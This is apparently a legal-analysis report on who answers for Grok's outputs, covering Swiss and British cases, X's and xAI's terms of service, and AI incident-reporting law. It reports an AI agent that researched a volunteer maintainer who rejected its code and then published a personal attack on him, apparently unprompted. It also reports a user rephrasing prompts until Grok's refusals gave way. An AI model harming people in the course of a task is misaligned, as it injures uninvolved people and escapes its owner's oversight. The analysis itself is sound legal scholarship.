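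The posts about Islam and Hinduism received less attention but may have been the most serious legally. In England and Wales, abusive words can be an offence if they are likely to stir up racial hatred. The law on religious hatred is much narrower. The words must be threatening, the speaker must intend to stir up hatred, and the statute expressly protects ridicule and insult of a religion. Which law applies therefore depends on whether Grok attacked a faith or people of a particular ethnic origin. Sky News described "racist vitriol" but did not print the posts.

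Falsehood alone rarely makes a post criminal. Under the new offence of false communication, the sender must know the message is false and intend it to cause real psychological or physical harm to someone likely to see it. That is narrower than the Conservative MP John Whittingdale suggested at the hearing, when he mentioned the offence and said platforms are liable if they spread what is provably false. A user who wanted Jota's family to read the murder accusation might be guilty, but recklessness isn't enough, so a user who only wanted laughs from rival supporters would not be, even if he realised the family might see it.

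The families of the 97 have even less recourse in civil law. In Britain nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, and Liverpool supporters are too large a group for one of them to sue over an accusation against them all. Campact, by contrast, got an injunction over a far milder error about its funding.

### The complaint in Bern

On 10 March, an X user asked Grok in German for a vulgar roast of Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister and, until the end of 2025, its president. Hirt and Luthi's *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* reported that Grok responded with expletives about her and her work. The user was a pensioner, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*. By 12 March he had deleted the post and his exchange with Grok.

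Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult with the Bern public prosecutor on 20 March, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok's Sexist Outburst* (2026) gives the date as 24 March. She directed the complaint against persons unknown because her office knew the user only by his screen name, and she asked the prosecutor to assess whether X was also responsible. The user later told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that he was conducting a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do.

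The prosecutor's office opened an investigation that spring, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*. As of December 2026, no charge or other decision has become public.

#### What the prosecutors must decide

Insult is a more natural charge against the user than defamation, which in Swiss law requires an accusation of dishonourable conduct. A string of expletives may not contain one. Curiosity about the technology is no defence if he knew he would get a public insult to a real person. It is harder to decide whether he insulted Keller-Sutter at all, since Grok chose the words. According to World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok*, there is no clear Swiss case law on this, and a professor at the University of St. Gallen considers the user the most likely to face prosecution.

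Keller-Sutter's spokesperson wants prosecutors to examine whether the people responsible at X made Grok available knowing that others could use it to commit offences, or even intending them to, or whether they breached a duty of care. As in Stancil's case, general knowledge that Grok can be misused proves little. The dates are better evidence, because by 10 March X had already deleted several abusive roasts and its representative had promised Parliament that engineers were working on the problem. One day is not long to retrain or re-instruct a model, but xAI had shown in July 2025 that it could switch off Grok's written replies.

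If the Swiss criminal code's rules on publications cover Grok's text, a prosecutor who identifies the pensioner as its author may have no case against X. When someone commits an offence through a publication, the code generally punishes only the author. If the authorities can't identify the author or bring him before a Swiss court, they can prosecute the editor or whoever else was responsible for publishing. That person faces up to three years in prison for intentionally failing to prevent the publication, or a fine if the failure was negligent.

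### Are the words the user's?

Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued that it makes no sense to hold X or Musk responsible for what users tell Grok to do, because Grok is "merely a tool" that generates nothing without a prompt. Grok's replies to its critics contained the same defence. It wrote that it had produced the roasts "strictly because users prompted me explicitly", with "no initiation of harm on my end".

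Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The user asked for abuse.
2. Grok obeyed and added nothing of its own.
3. A person who uses a tool to produce words is their only author.

It follows that the words are the user's and that nobody else should answer for them.

Nobody disputes that the users in these cases asked for abuse. In the Jota case, the rest of the argument is also plausible, because the user wrote "brother killer" and Grok expanded on it, much as Tay had posted the sentences people dictated to it.

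The Hillsborough post is harder to explain this way, because the user never wrote that the supporters had caused the disaster. Grok added that accusation, presumably because people have repeated it so often since 1989. It could have been vulgar about the club, or even about Hillsborough, without giving a false account of how 97 people died. The user named the disaster and asked for the worst, so he probably expected something like this, which is a good reason to hold him responsible. X is also responsible, because its model supplied the false accusation.

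A user who tags @grok also can't read the public reply before it appears. A politician, by contrast, can cross out any line of a ghostwritten speech before delivering it, so it is fair to treat the speech as the politician's own. In the Swiss case, however, Swissinfo reports that the pensioner shared Grok's text on X himself. If so, he had read the insults and decided to publish them, which makes the claim that they became his much stronger.

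After insulting Keller-Sutter, Grok offered to write the pensioner something more extreme or to insult someone else. The offer insults nobody, so it adds nothing to the charge, and it may only reflect chatbots' common habit of ending an answer by proposing more help. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok merely obeyed, because the pensioner hadn't asked for the offer and the habit comes from how the developer trained or instructed the model.

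The biggest difference between Grok and an ordinary tool is that Grok's operator can make it refuse requests. Will Stancil said that Grok used to turn down violent requests about him, and in January 2026 X announced limits on what Grok would do to photographs. X can hardly claim that it had no control over the football posts, since its own representative called them unacceptable and said X had acted on them under its policies. If those policies already prohibited the posts, Grok broke the rules of its operator's own platform by publishing them.

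X's power to refuse is a separate ground for holding it responsible, but it doesn't make X the author, any more than it makes a printer the author of a leaflet. *KI ohne Verantwortung?* (Beck and Nussbaum, 2026) makes a related argument about criminal law and Grok's sexualised images. It argues that the problem is structural and goes beyond individual misconduct when a single platform can generate content, spread it and design the system that does both.

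The argument therefore supports holding the user responsible, but it doesn't excuse the company, because it relies on a statement having only one responsible party, which isn't true even of statements in newspapers.

### The case for satire on request

X could be right to allow some of Grok's roasts even if it shares responsibility for them. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, told Swissinfo that free expression also protects "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements, and that this protection is especially important for speech about politicians. He sees Keller-Sutter's complaint as part of a trend in which democratic politicians, sceptical of AI, call for tighter rules. One of his examples is India's confrontation with Google, whose model had suggested that some experts considered Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist.

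Mocking ministers is an old and useful form of satire. Most people aren't very good at it, and a bot that writes roasts can give a pensioner something like a professional gag writer's help. As with accurate criticism in the German cases, strict liability would give X an incentive to block jokes about politicians altogether, because a filter can't reliably distinguish a rude joke that makes a point from mere abuse. Large fines strengthen that incentive, and Reason magazine put the maximum British fine for X at more than $380 million.

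The magazine also worries about users, citing a report in The Times that British police arrest an average of 33 people a day over offensive online messages. Its main example, Lucy Connolly, is a poor one. The magazine presents her as a critic of mass immigration, but she received her 31-month prison sentence after pleading guilty to stirring up racial hatred with a tweet about setting fire to hotels full of asylum seekers.

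The Swiss finance ministry argues that free speech is not at issue because the post was "a blatant denigration of a woman" and not political debate. A minister's own office is badly placed to judge what counts as political debate, as Turkey's use of its insult laws shows. But sexualised abuse also drives people out of public debate. Swissinfo cites a study of politically engaged women in Germany by the Technical University of Munich and the organisation HateAid. Nearly one in four of those who had experienced online abuse had considered giving up their professional engagement. Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, which works against online hate, said that abuse which used to take time and effort now takes seconds.

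The free-speech case is strong for jokes about what Keller-Sutter did in office, but weak for sexual insults unrelated to it. It hardly applies to the Jota post, which accused a dead footballer of a murder that never happened. Without banning roasts, X could make Grok refuse to invent crimes and deliver its coarsest material only in a private chat. The user would then decide whether to publish that material under his own name, which would make it much more accurate to say that the words are his.

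### An attack apparently without a request

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a man, apparently without any user asking for it. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes the case. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews contributions to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts that is downloaded around 130 million times a month. He rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then collected public information about him, including his past code contributions, and published a blog post that portrayed him as insecure and driven by ego and fear of competition. Search engines indexed the post, and journalists covered it.

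Unlike a social platform's chatbot, MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a system that lets people give an AI program a personality and goals and have it work across the internet with little supervision. Outsiders can't easily rule out that its owner ordered the attack. But if nobody did, the argument that the words belong to whoever requested them doesn't apply. One could still call the owner the author, but he would not have imagined the text and might never have heard of the man it attacked.

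HIIG separates responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce one, and suggests that the second is the better basis when no human decided what to say. Shambaugh could then hold the owner to account for releasing the agent with so little supervision. He might still struggle to show that anyone could have expected a personal attack over rejected code, and the developer of the underlying model and the makers of OpenClaw could each blame the other or the owner. An American defamation claim would also be difficult, because much of the post was opinion about his motives. HIIG's approach is easier to apply to X, which runs Grok on its own platform and had several days' notice of the roasts before the one about Keller-Sutter.

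Shambaugh had rejected the code because MJ Rathbun had no human contact who could take responsibility for it. Matplotlib had just begun requiring one for every contribution because of a flood of poor AI-generated submissions.

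## What the terms of service say about the chatbot's output

The companies behind Grok require anyone who opens an account to accept terms of service that make the user responsible for the chatbot's output. X's terms cover Grok on X, including @grok's public replies, while SpaceXSI's consumer terms cover the standalone app and website.

### How the clauses changed

X announced its current terms on 16 December 2025 in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). From 15 January 2026, users would be responsible for what they post and create, including prompts and outputs. ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Content Compliance* preserves the clause, which covers "any inputs, prompts, outputs, and/or information obtained or created through the Services".

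Until then, X's responsibility clause didn't mention AI output. Diffchecker's *X Terms of Service Difference Sept 2023 and Nov 2024*, a side-by-side copy of the two earlier versions, shows that both made users responsible for content they "provide" and made all content "the sole responsibility of the person who originated such Content". The 2024 version was in force when Grok posted about Will Stancil and Campact. If a court decided that xAI had originated those posts, X's own contract would assign responsibility for them to xAI.

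The older terms were also in force during the eleven days in which Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, by CCDH's estimate. The new terms took effect the day after X announced that Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothing. They also added a ban on jailbreaking (wording prompts to get round a chatbot's safeguards), according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

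xAI had made users responsible for output earlier than X did. SpaceXSI's terms of 2 January 2025, when the company was still xAI, covered both input and output and warned that answers might be offensive. They also contained an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses and legal costs. The same document described an "Unhinged Mode" whose answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive".

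| Version | Company | Main points on the chatbot's output |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | X | Users answer for content they provide |
| 15 November 2024 | X | Same responsibility clause; disputes move from California to Texas |
| 2 January 2025 | xAI | Users answer for input and output; indemnity with seven grounds |
| 15 January 2026 | X | Responsibility clause now names prompts and outputs |
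| 10 April 2026 | xAI | One-sentence indemnity; terms exclude Grok on X |
| 9 October 2026 | X | Users also answer for features that act autonomously on their behalf |
| 27 October 2026 | SpaceXSI | Company disclaims responsibility for output and liability for reputational harm |

xAI revised its terms more often than the table shows, so some of its changes may be older than the version listed. X explained its October revision in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026).

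In April 2026, a year after xAI had bought X's parent, the developer's terms still described xAI as "a separate company from X Corp." That was correct under company law, but a user could easily have misunderstood it. SpaceXSI's October version omits the statement and lists X among the company's affiliates.

The developer's terms have warned of crude or violent answers since at least January 2025. Under the current wording, a user who chooses certain features or writes in coarse language may get coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence. This fairly describes tone mirroring, but it doesn't cover a user who asks a polite question and gets an antisemitic answer. The terms also include a more general warning that output may be offensive.

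Meta's general terms, like X's, limit the company's liability to a user. The limit has long been $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Meta AI's chat windows have also warned that some messages may be inaccurate or inappropriate. In the Starbuck case, though, someone at a motorcycle dealership received the answer about the Capitol riot. Any warning went to the dealership rather than to Robby Starbuck, and he had not agreed to anything by being the subject of its question.

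### What a contract can and can't settle

Terms of service let a company suspend its users, choose the court in which they must sue, and decide whether it or the user bears a loss. The company can't enforce those terms against an outsider such as Campact, which had not agreed to them. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which X disclaims liability "to you or others" for what users and third parties share, but the "others" have not agreed to that. The clause also fits Grok's output poorly. xAI was hardly a third party after it bought X's parent, since X's 2024 terms counted its parents and affiliates among the "X Entities" that the disclaimers protect.

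A contract can't displace criminal law. If a user and a chatbot's operator agree that the user is responsible for output, a prosecutor in Bern can still investigate both. European courts can also disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts. SpaceXSI doesn't apply its indemnity to consumers in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland. It chooses Irish law for them but accepts that they keep the mandatory protections of the country where they live.

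Many victims, however, have accounts of their own and so aren't outsiders. Since November 2024, X's terms have required disputes over other people's use of the service to be heard in Texas, and SpaceXSI's terms contain a similar clause. If a stranger uses Grok to undress a woman in an image, X may therefore cite its contract with her, even if she opened her account years ago to follow the news.

Ashley St. Clair is in roughly this position. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms by suing in New York. She called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). xAI later asked the Texas court to let its case continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The company was still pursuing the case in August 2026.

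Courts in California have been less accommodating. By mid-August 2026, a federal judge had refused to transfer a user's privacy suit to Texas because Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The following month, a federal judge there also declined to transfer or pause a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

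Courts may still enforce the Texas clause despite these rulings. In the San José deepfake case, the company said that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's version, according to KQED. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. One plaintiff had opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future revisions. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent on whether updated terms bind existing users, and that the outcome often depends on the design of the screen.

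### A neutral question and a large bill

The indemnity is the harshest of these clauses, and an invented case shows how far it could reach. Tom, who sings in a choir in Texas, asks Grok in its app, "Who is Anna Berg, our new treasurer?" Grok falsely answers that she was convicted of stealing €40,000 from an employer. Tom asks her about it, and she sues SpaceXSI for defamation. The company spends $200,000 on its defence.

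Berg has never opened a Grok account, so the terms don't limit her claim. The $100 cap, the choice of Texas courts and the shortened deadlines for suing apply only between SpaceXSI and its users. The company can still use its warnings as evidence that Tom wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, as OpenAI did in *Walters*. That argument is about how Tom read the answer, so it doesn't depend on Berg having agreed to the terms.

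She has no good claim against Tom, because he only put a question to a chatbot and then to her. If he had forwarded the answer to the whole choir, he would have published the accusation himself.

If Tom quarrels with Berg, loses his place in the choir and wants compensation, he can claim very little from SpaceXSI. He has accepted the service "as is" and agreed not to rely on its output as the truth. The terms limit his claim to $100 or the amount he paid for the service, whichever is greater, unless he can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

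But SpaceXSI has a claim against Tom. Under section 11 of its terms, he must "defend, indemnify, and hold" the company harmless from claims "arising from or related to your use of the Service and Output". Berg's suit relates to Tom's use of the service, because Grok produced the accusation in answer to Tom's question. The clause applies even if Tom broke no rule, intended no harm and wasn't careless. Read literally, it makes him liable for the $200,000 and for any damages Berg wins.

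A Texas court probably would not enforce the clause this way. Under Texas law, a company can't use an indemnity to pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the clause expressly covers that negligence and is conspicuous. The state's Supreme Court has applied the first requirement to legal fees too. Berg's suit would accuse SpaceXSI of at least negligence, which the indemnity does not mention. The indemnity may also fail the second requirement, because the company printed it in ordinary type between disclaimers of warranty and liability in capitals. Tom could also argue that nobody drew his attention to the terms, or that the clause is too one-sided to enforce.

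No company is known to have tried to collect from a user like Tom, and the publicity would be terrible. Even without a lawsuit, the clause may discourage a user who has read it from telling Berg what Grok wrote about her, and she may have no other way of finding out.

If Tom instead asks his question by tagging @grok on X, SpaceXSI's indemnity doesn't apply, because its terms exclude Grok on X. X's 2023 and 2024 terms had no indemnity for users' content. X could argue that Tom took responsibility for the output in January 2026 and that the output was unlawful. But he couldn't have checked it before it appeared in the thread. SpaceXSI's indemnity also wouldn't apply to a reader in Hamburg who used the app, because that reader would be a European consumer.

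### xAI v. Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man, for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February, according to Quartz (2026). Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported that police also arrested three other men and that the charges are for sexual exploitation of a minor. The civil suit is separate from that prosecution.

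xAI accuses Harwood of opening several accounts under false identities and turning non-sexual photographs into explicit images. By its account, Grok refused his prompts, and he kept submitting altered versions to get round the refusals. The company says this breached its bans on violating people's privacy and on sexualising children. It wants damages, a permanent ban on Harwood's use of the platform and an order that he cover its costs if his victims sue.

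xAI's 12-page complaint against a Grok user opens with a screenshot of Elon Musk's January warning that people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. xAI presents Grok as a tool that is harmful only when misused. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes it as "open and truth-seeking" but not "a safe harbor for illegal, harmful, or abusive conduct". xAI also says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

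The facts xAI alleges are strong against Harwood, because someone who rewrites a prompt after a refusal knows that the company doesn't want the image made. They are less helpful to the claim that Grok is a neutral tool, since a neutral tool doesn't refuse requests. As Stanciuc points out, xAI doesn't deny that Grok can produce such material. If Grok refused at first and complied after enough rephrasing, its safeguards failed, and building them was xAI's job.

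The indemnity is the more ambitious part of the case. Techdirt found no sign that Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so there may not yet be any bill for him to pay, though a court could perhaps declare that he must pay future ones. The Texas rule on negligence would then matter, because victims would probably accuse xAI of releasing Grok without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the clause "clear and conspicuous", which is how Texas law requires it to appear. But the quoted clause, though longer than Tom's, doesn't mention xAI's own negligence either.

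That wording also differs from the January 2025 and April 2026 terms. It may come from a version in force between them, which would make sense if Harwood used Grok before his arrest in February. xAI would still have to prove which terms he accepted.

Techdirt, which generally favours holding users liable instead of platforms, was also uneasy that the suit's breach-of-contract argument doesn't depend on a crime. The terms prohibit "harmful" and "abusive" activities as well as illegal ones, so xAI could use the same theory against someone who asked the app for a vulgar joke about a football club. Such a user would be much less culpable than Harwood and have far less reason to expect a federal lawsuit.

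Harwood had not publicly responded to the civil complaint two days after the filing. As of December 2026, no ruling in the case is public. The judge, Reed O'Connor, is also presiding over xAI's suit against St. Clair.

### Whether X's rules bind its own bot

X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) defines the company's terms as its legal terms together with its rules and policies, so X's conduct rules are part of its contract with users. Those rules forbid users to threaten, incite or glorify violence, and to harass people or encourage others to do so. A human account that had posted Grok's fantasies about Will Stancil would have broken several of them. The rules don't cover defamation in general, so the false but calmly worded sentence about Campact's funding would not have broken any.

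It is less clear whether @grok has to follow them. Software can't accept a contract, but under X's 2024 terms, a person who accepted them on behalf of a company bound that company. If xAI opened the @grok account this way, the rules bound xAI as they would any other company with an account on X. If X itself runs the account, it can't breach a contract with itself.

The practical difference is small, because under the terms X "may" act on violations but doesn't have to. American courts have generally declined to read such rules as a promise to protect one user from another. Stancil could argue that a platform's own bot is different, but he would still need a court to find a promise in terms that X worded to avoid making one. He might do better to treat the published rules as advertising. Virginia and Oregon already accuse the companies of misdescribing their safeguards, and a rule against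 threats that the platform doesn't apply to its own bot could support a similar claim.

In the EU, Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their restrictions diligently and objectively. That duty applies to information that users provide, so X could argue that the duty doesn't cover posts by its own chatbot.

X suspended @grok once, briefly, on 11 August 2025. The reason remains uncertain. When the account returned, Grok gave users several explanations. One was that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Other replies mentioned the rule on hateful conduct, a technical bug or a wave of user reports. Musk said the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

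Musk was probably right that Grok didn't have access to the reason for its suspension, since its contradictory answers look like guesses assembled from what people were posting. It is unclear whether his own explanation was complete, because X published no account of which system had acted or why. The episode shows that X's software could suspend @grok like any other account.

It is poor evidence that X holds the bot to its rules. After the posts of July 2025, xAI switched off Grok's written replies for a time, but X is not known to have treated the account as a repeat offender. X has removed individual posts, including some of the football roasts, so it does apply its rules to what @grok posts, at least after strong complaints. It is not known to have deliberately suspended @grok, a penalty that human users risk.

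### How to report a Grok reply

A public answer from @grok is a post, so users can report it through the menu on every X post. X's help page on Grok doesn't mention this. It warns that Grok may "confidently provide factually incorrect information", recommends checking its answers, and says users can give feedback with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. X and xAI may use a conversation rated this way for training, even if the user has opted out of such use.

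A thumbs-down is a weak form of complaint because it might mean that an answer was dull, too long or libellous, and it doesn't identify which sentence was false. Notice matters so much in American defamation suits that someone accused of a crime by a chatbot would do better to report the post, keep a dated screenshot and write to the company's lawyers with evidence that the claim is untrue.

Under the Australian part of SpaceXSI's terms, users of the standalone service can report a problem by tapping three dots and choosing "Report Issue" or by sending an email, and they can take complaints to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The European part gives an email address for matters under the Digital Services Act. Both are useful to a person who has seen the answer, but if Grok calls Anna Berg a thief in Tom's private chat, only Tom sees the answer and the report button.

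## Which of these incidents had to be reported

When a user reports a Grok reply, the complaint stays with the company. Most of the laws on whether the company must then tell a public authority are less than three years old. No law clearly required xAI to report any of the four main text incidents: the antisemitic posts of July 2025, the violent posts about Will Stancil, the false statement about Campact and the insults of March 2026. If all four happened again in December 2026, the antisemitic posts would come closest to triggering a duty to report.

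### What European law requires

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Only the last is likely to cover a harmful statement. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms.

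Article 73 is one of two articles that attach duties to this definition. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own names. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several countries. The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

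Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but no system falls under it yet because a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay makes little difference to Grok. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not general chatbots. The nearest entry covers systems whose provider intends them to influence elections or people's votes, so a bot that merely answers political questions falls outside it. If Grok did count as high-risk, its provider would report to the European Commission's AI Office, which now has sole charge of AI built into very large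 platforms.

Article 55 is more relevant. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under *Article 55*, the provider must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents to the AI Office. The duty began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

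Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both qualify, though Grok 4 was released less than four weeks before the cutoff. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, later versions developed from the same large training run count as the same model, so an updated Grok 4 might keep the later deadline, while a newly trained model would not. It is unclear whether the model behind @grok in March 2026 was an updated version or a newly trained model.

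#### The chapter xAI signed

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act, gives the details, but signing it is voluntary. xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that xAI did not sign the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright.

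The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms, including a breach of fundamental-rights law. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must also look for incidents in the press, on social media and in incident databases, and tell users how to report them.

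The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update it every four weeks while the problem lasts and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The Commission's form for these reports dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

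The Code uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, so when xAI signed, it accepted reporting deadlines and a required level of detail, but not a duty to report more kinds of harm.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4 above that. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

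SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its own developer outside a test, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

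A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. The legislature amended it in early 2026 to bring its definitions close to California's. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

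### The four incidents under each rule

In the table, "then" means the law at the time of the incident. "Now" means the law in December 2026, applied as if the same output came from a model released since August 2025, so the transitional period for older models doesn't apply.

| Rule | Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Stancil posts, July 2025 | Campact statement, August 2025 | Insults, March 2026 |
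|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Then: no, not yet applicable. Now: no, Grok isn't high-risk | Then: no, not yet applicable. Now: no, Grok isn't high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Then: no, duty began in August 2025. Now: arguable, if hate speech on this scale breaches EU law | Then: no, duty began in August 2025. Now: no, unless the posts seriously harmed his health | Then: no, older models had until 2027. Now: no, defamation is a matter of national law | Then: arguable for the racist posts, if the model was new enough; no for the rest. Now: arguable for the racist posts only |
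| Code of Practice | Then: no, xAI hadn't signed. Now: arguable, as under Article 55 | Then: no, xAI hadn't signed. Now: no, same definition as Article 55 | Then: no, same definition as Article 55. Now: no, for the same reason | Then: arguable for the racist posts, as under Article 55. Now: the same |
| SB 53 | Then: no, not yet in effect. Now: no, no physical harm | Then: no, not yet in effect. Now: no, no physical harm | Then: no, no physical harm. Now: no, for the same reason |
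| RAISE Act | Then: no, not yet law. Now: no, starts in January 2027 | Then: no, not yet law. Now: no, starts in January 2027 | Then: no, not yet in effect. Now: no, starts in January 2027 |

The RAISE Act's start date will not change the outcome for incidents like these, because its threshold is so similar to California's.

### Whether defamation and hate speech breach fundamental-rights law

Every "arguable" in the table depends on the phrase about fundamental rights in Article 3(49). That phrase covers only breaches of EU law obligations meant to protect those rights, so violating someone's rights in a general sense isn't enough.

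Defamation mostly fails this test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, which courts have read to include reputation, but the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law. The EU has never harmonised defamation law. Campact won its injunction under German law, so xAI had breached a German obligation rather than an EU one.

There may be an exception for individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate, and its stated purpose is to protect a fundamental right. If Grok falsely tells a user in Hamburg that Anna Berg stole €40,000, that statement arguably breaches the rule. The privacy group noyb made this argument in a 2025 complaint about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered his sons. But the GDPR protects only living people, so it would not have helped Campact,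 an association, or the dead footballer Diogo Jota. A reporting duty based on the GDPR would also cover trivial errors, because a wrong date of birth breaches the same rule as a false accusation of theft.

The argument for required reporting is stronger for hate speech. A 2008 EU decision obliges member states to punish public incitement to hatred against racial and religious groups, as well as some forms of Holocaust denial. The decision binds governments, so a company that publishes such material breaks the national laws that implement it, not the decision itself. It is debatable whether those laws count as "obligations under Union law".

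The Digital Services Act binds X directly and explicitly aims to protect fundamental rights. But its risk duties fit poorly with the definition of a serious incident, which requires the incident to lead to the infringement. If X failed to assess Grok's risks, it broke the law before Grok posted anything, so the posts are evidence of the infringement but did not lead to it.

#### The Commission's narrow reading

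The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), and no final version is known. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would make companies report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples, none of which concerns speech, are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular backgrounds. The draft doesn't cover reports under Article 55, but it interprets a definition that both articles use, so the AI Office would need a good reason to read that definition differently under Article 55.

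Not everyone accepts so high a threshold. The legal analysis *AI Act incident notification* emphasises that "any" of the four harms triggers a report and finds no ranking of severity among them. The wording supports this, because harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment must be "serious", but the phrase on fundamental rights lacks that word. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines a serious AI incident in similar terms but requires a "serious" breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Commission answers that the whole definition concerns serious incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive many reports that need no action. The analysis fits the text better, but the Commission's reading is more workable.

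Even on that reading, the antisemitic posts of July 2025 could qualify, because Grok repeated one trope more than 100 times in an hour on a platform with tens of millions of European users. A single sentence about Campact's funding could not meet the same threshold. The March 2026 insults are a borderline case, and their two best-known targets, Liverpool supporters and Karin Keller-Sutter, were outside the EU, in Britain and Switzerland.

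A company could also deny that there was an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. xAI would have struggled to argue this in July 2025, since its own head of legal affairs called the affair "a bug". The argument is stronger for the roasts, because Grok did what users asked. X told a parliamentary committee that the replies were unacceptable, which suggests that it hadn't planned them, but another company might claim that its bot is supposed to be vulgar. However, the draft does count reasonably foreseeable misuse, and by March 2026 X could foresee that people would ask Grok to abuse someone.

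### Thresholds for catastrophes

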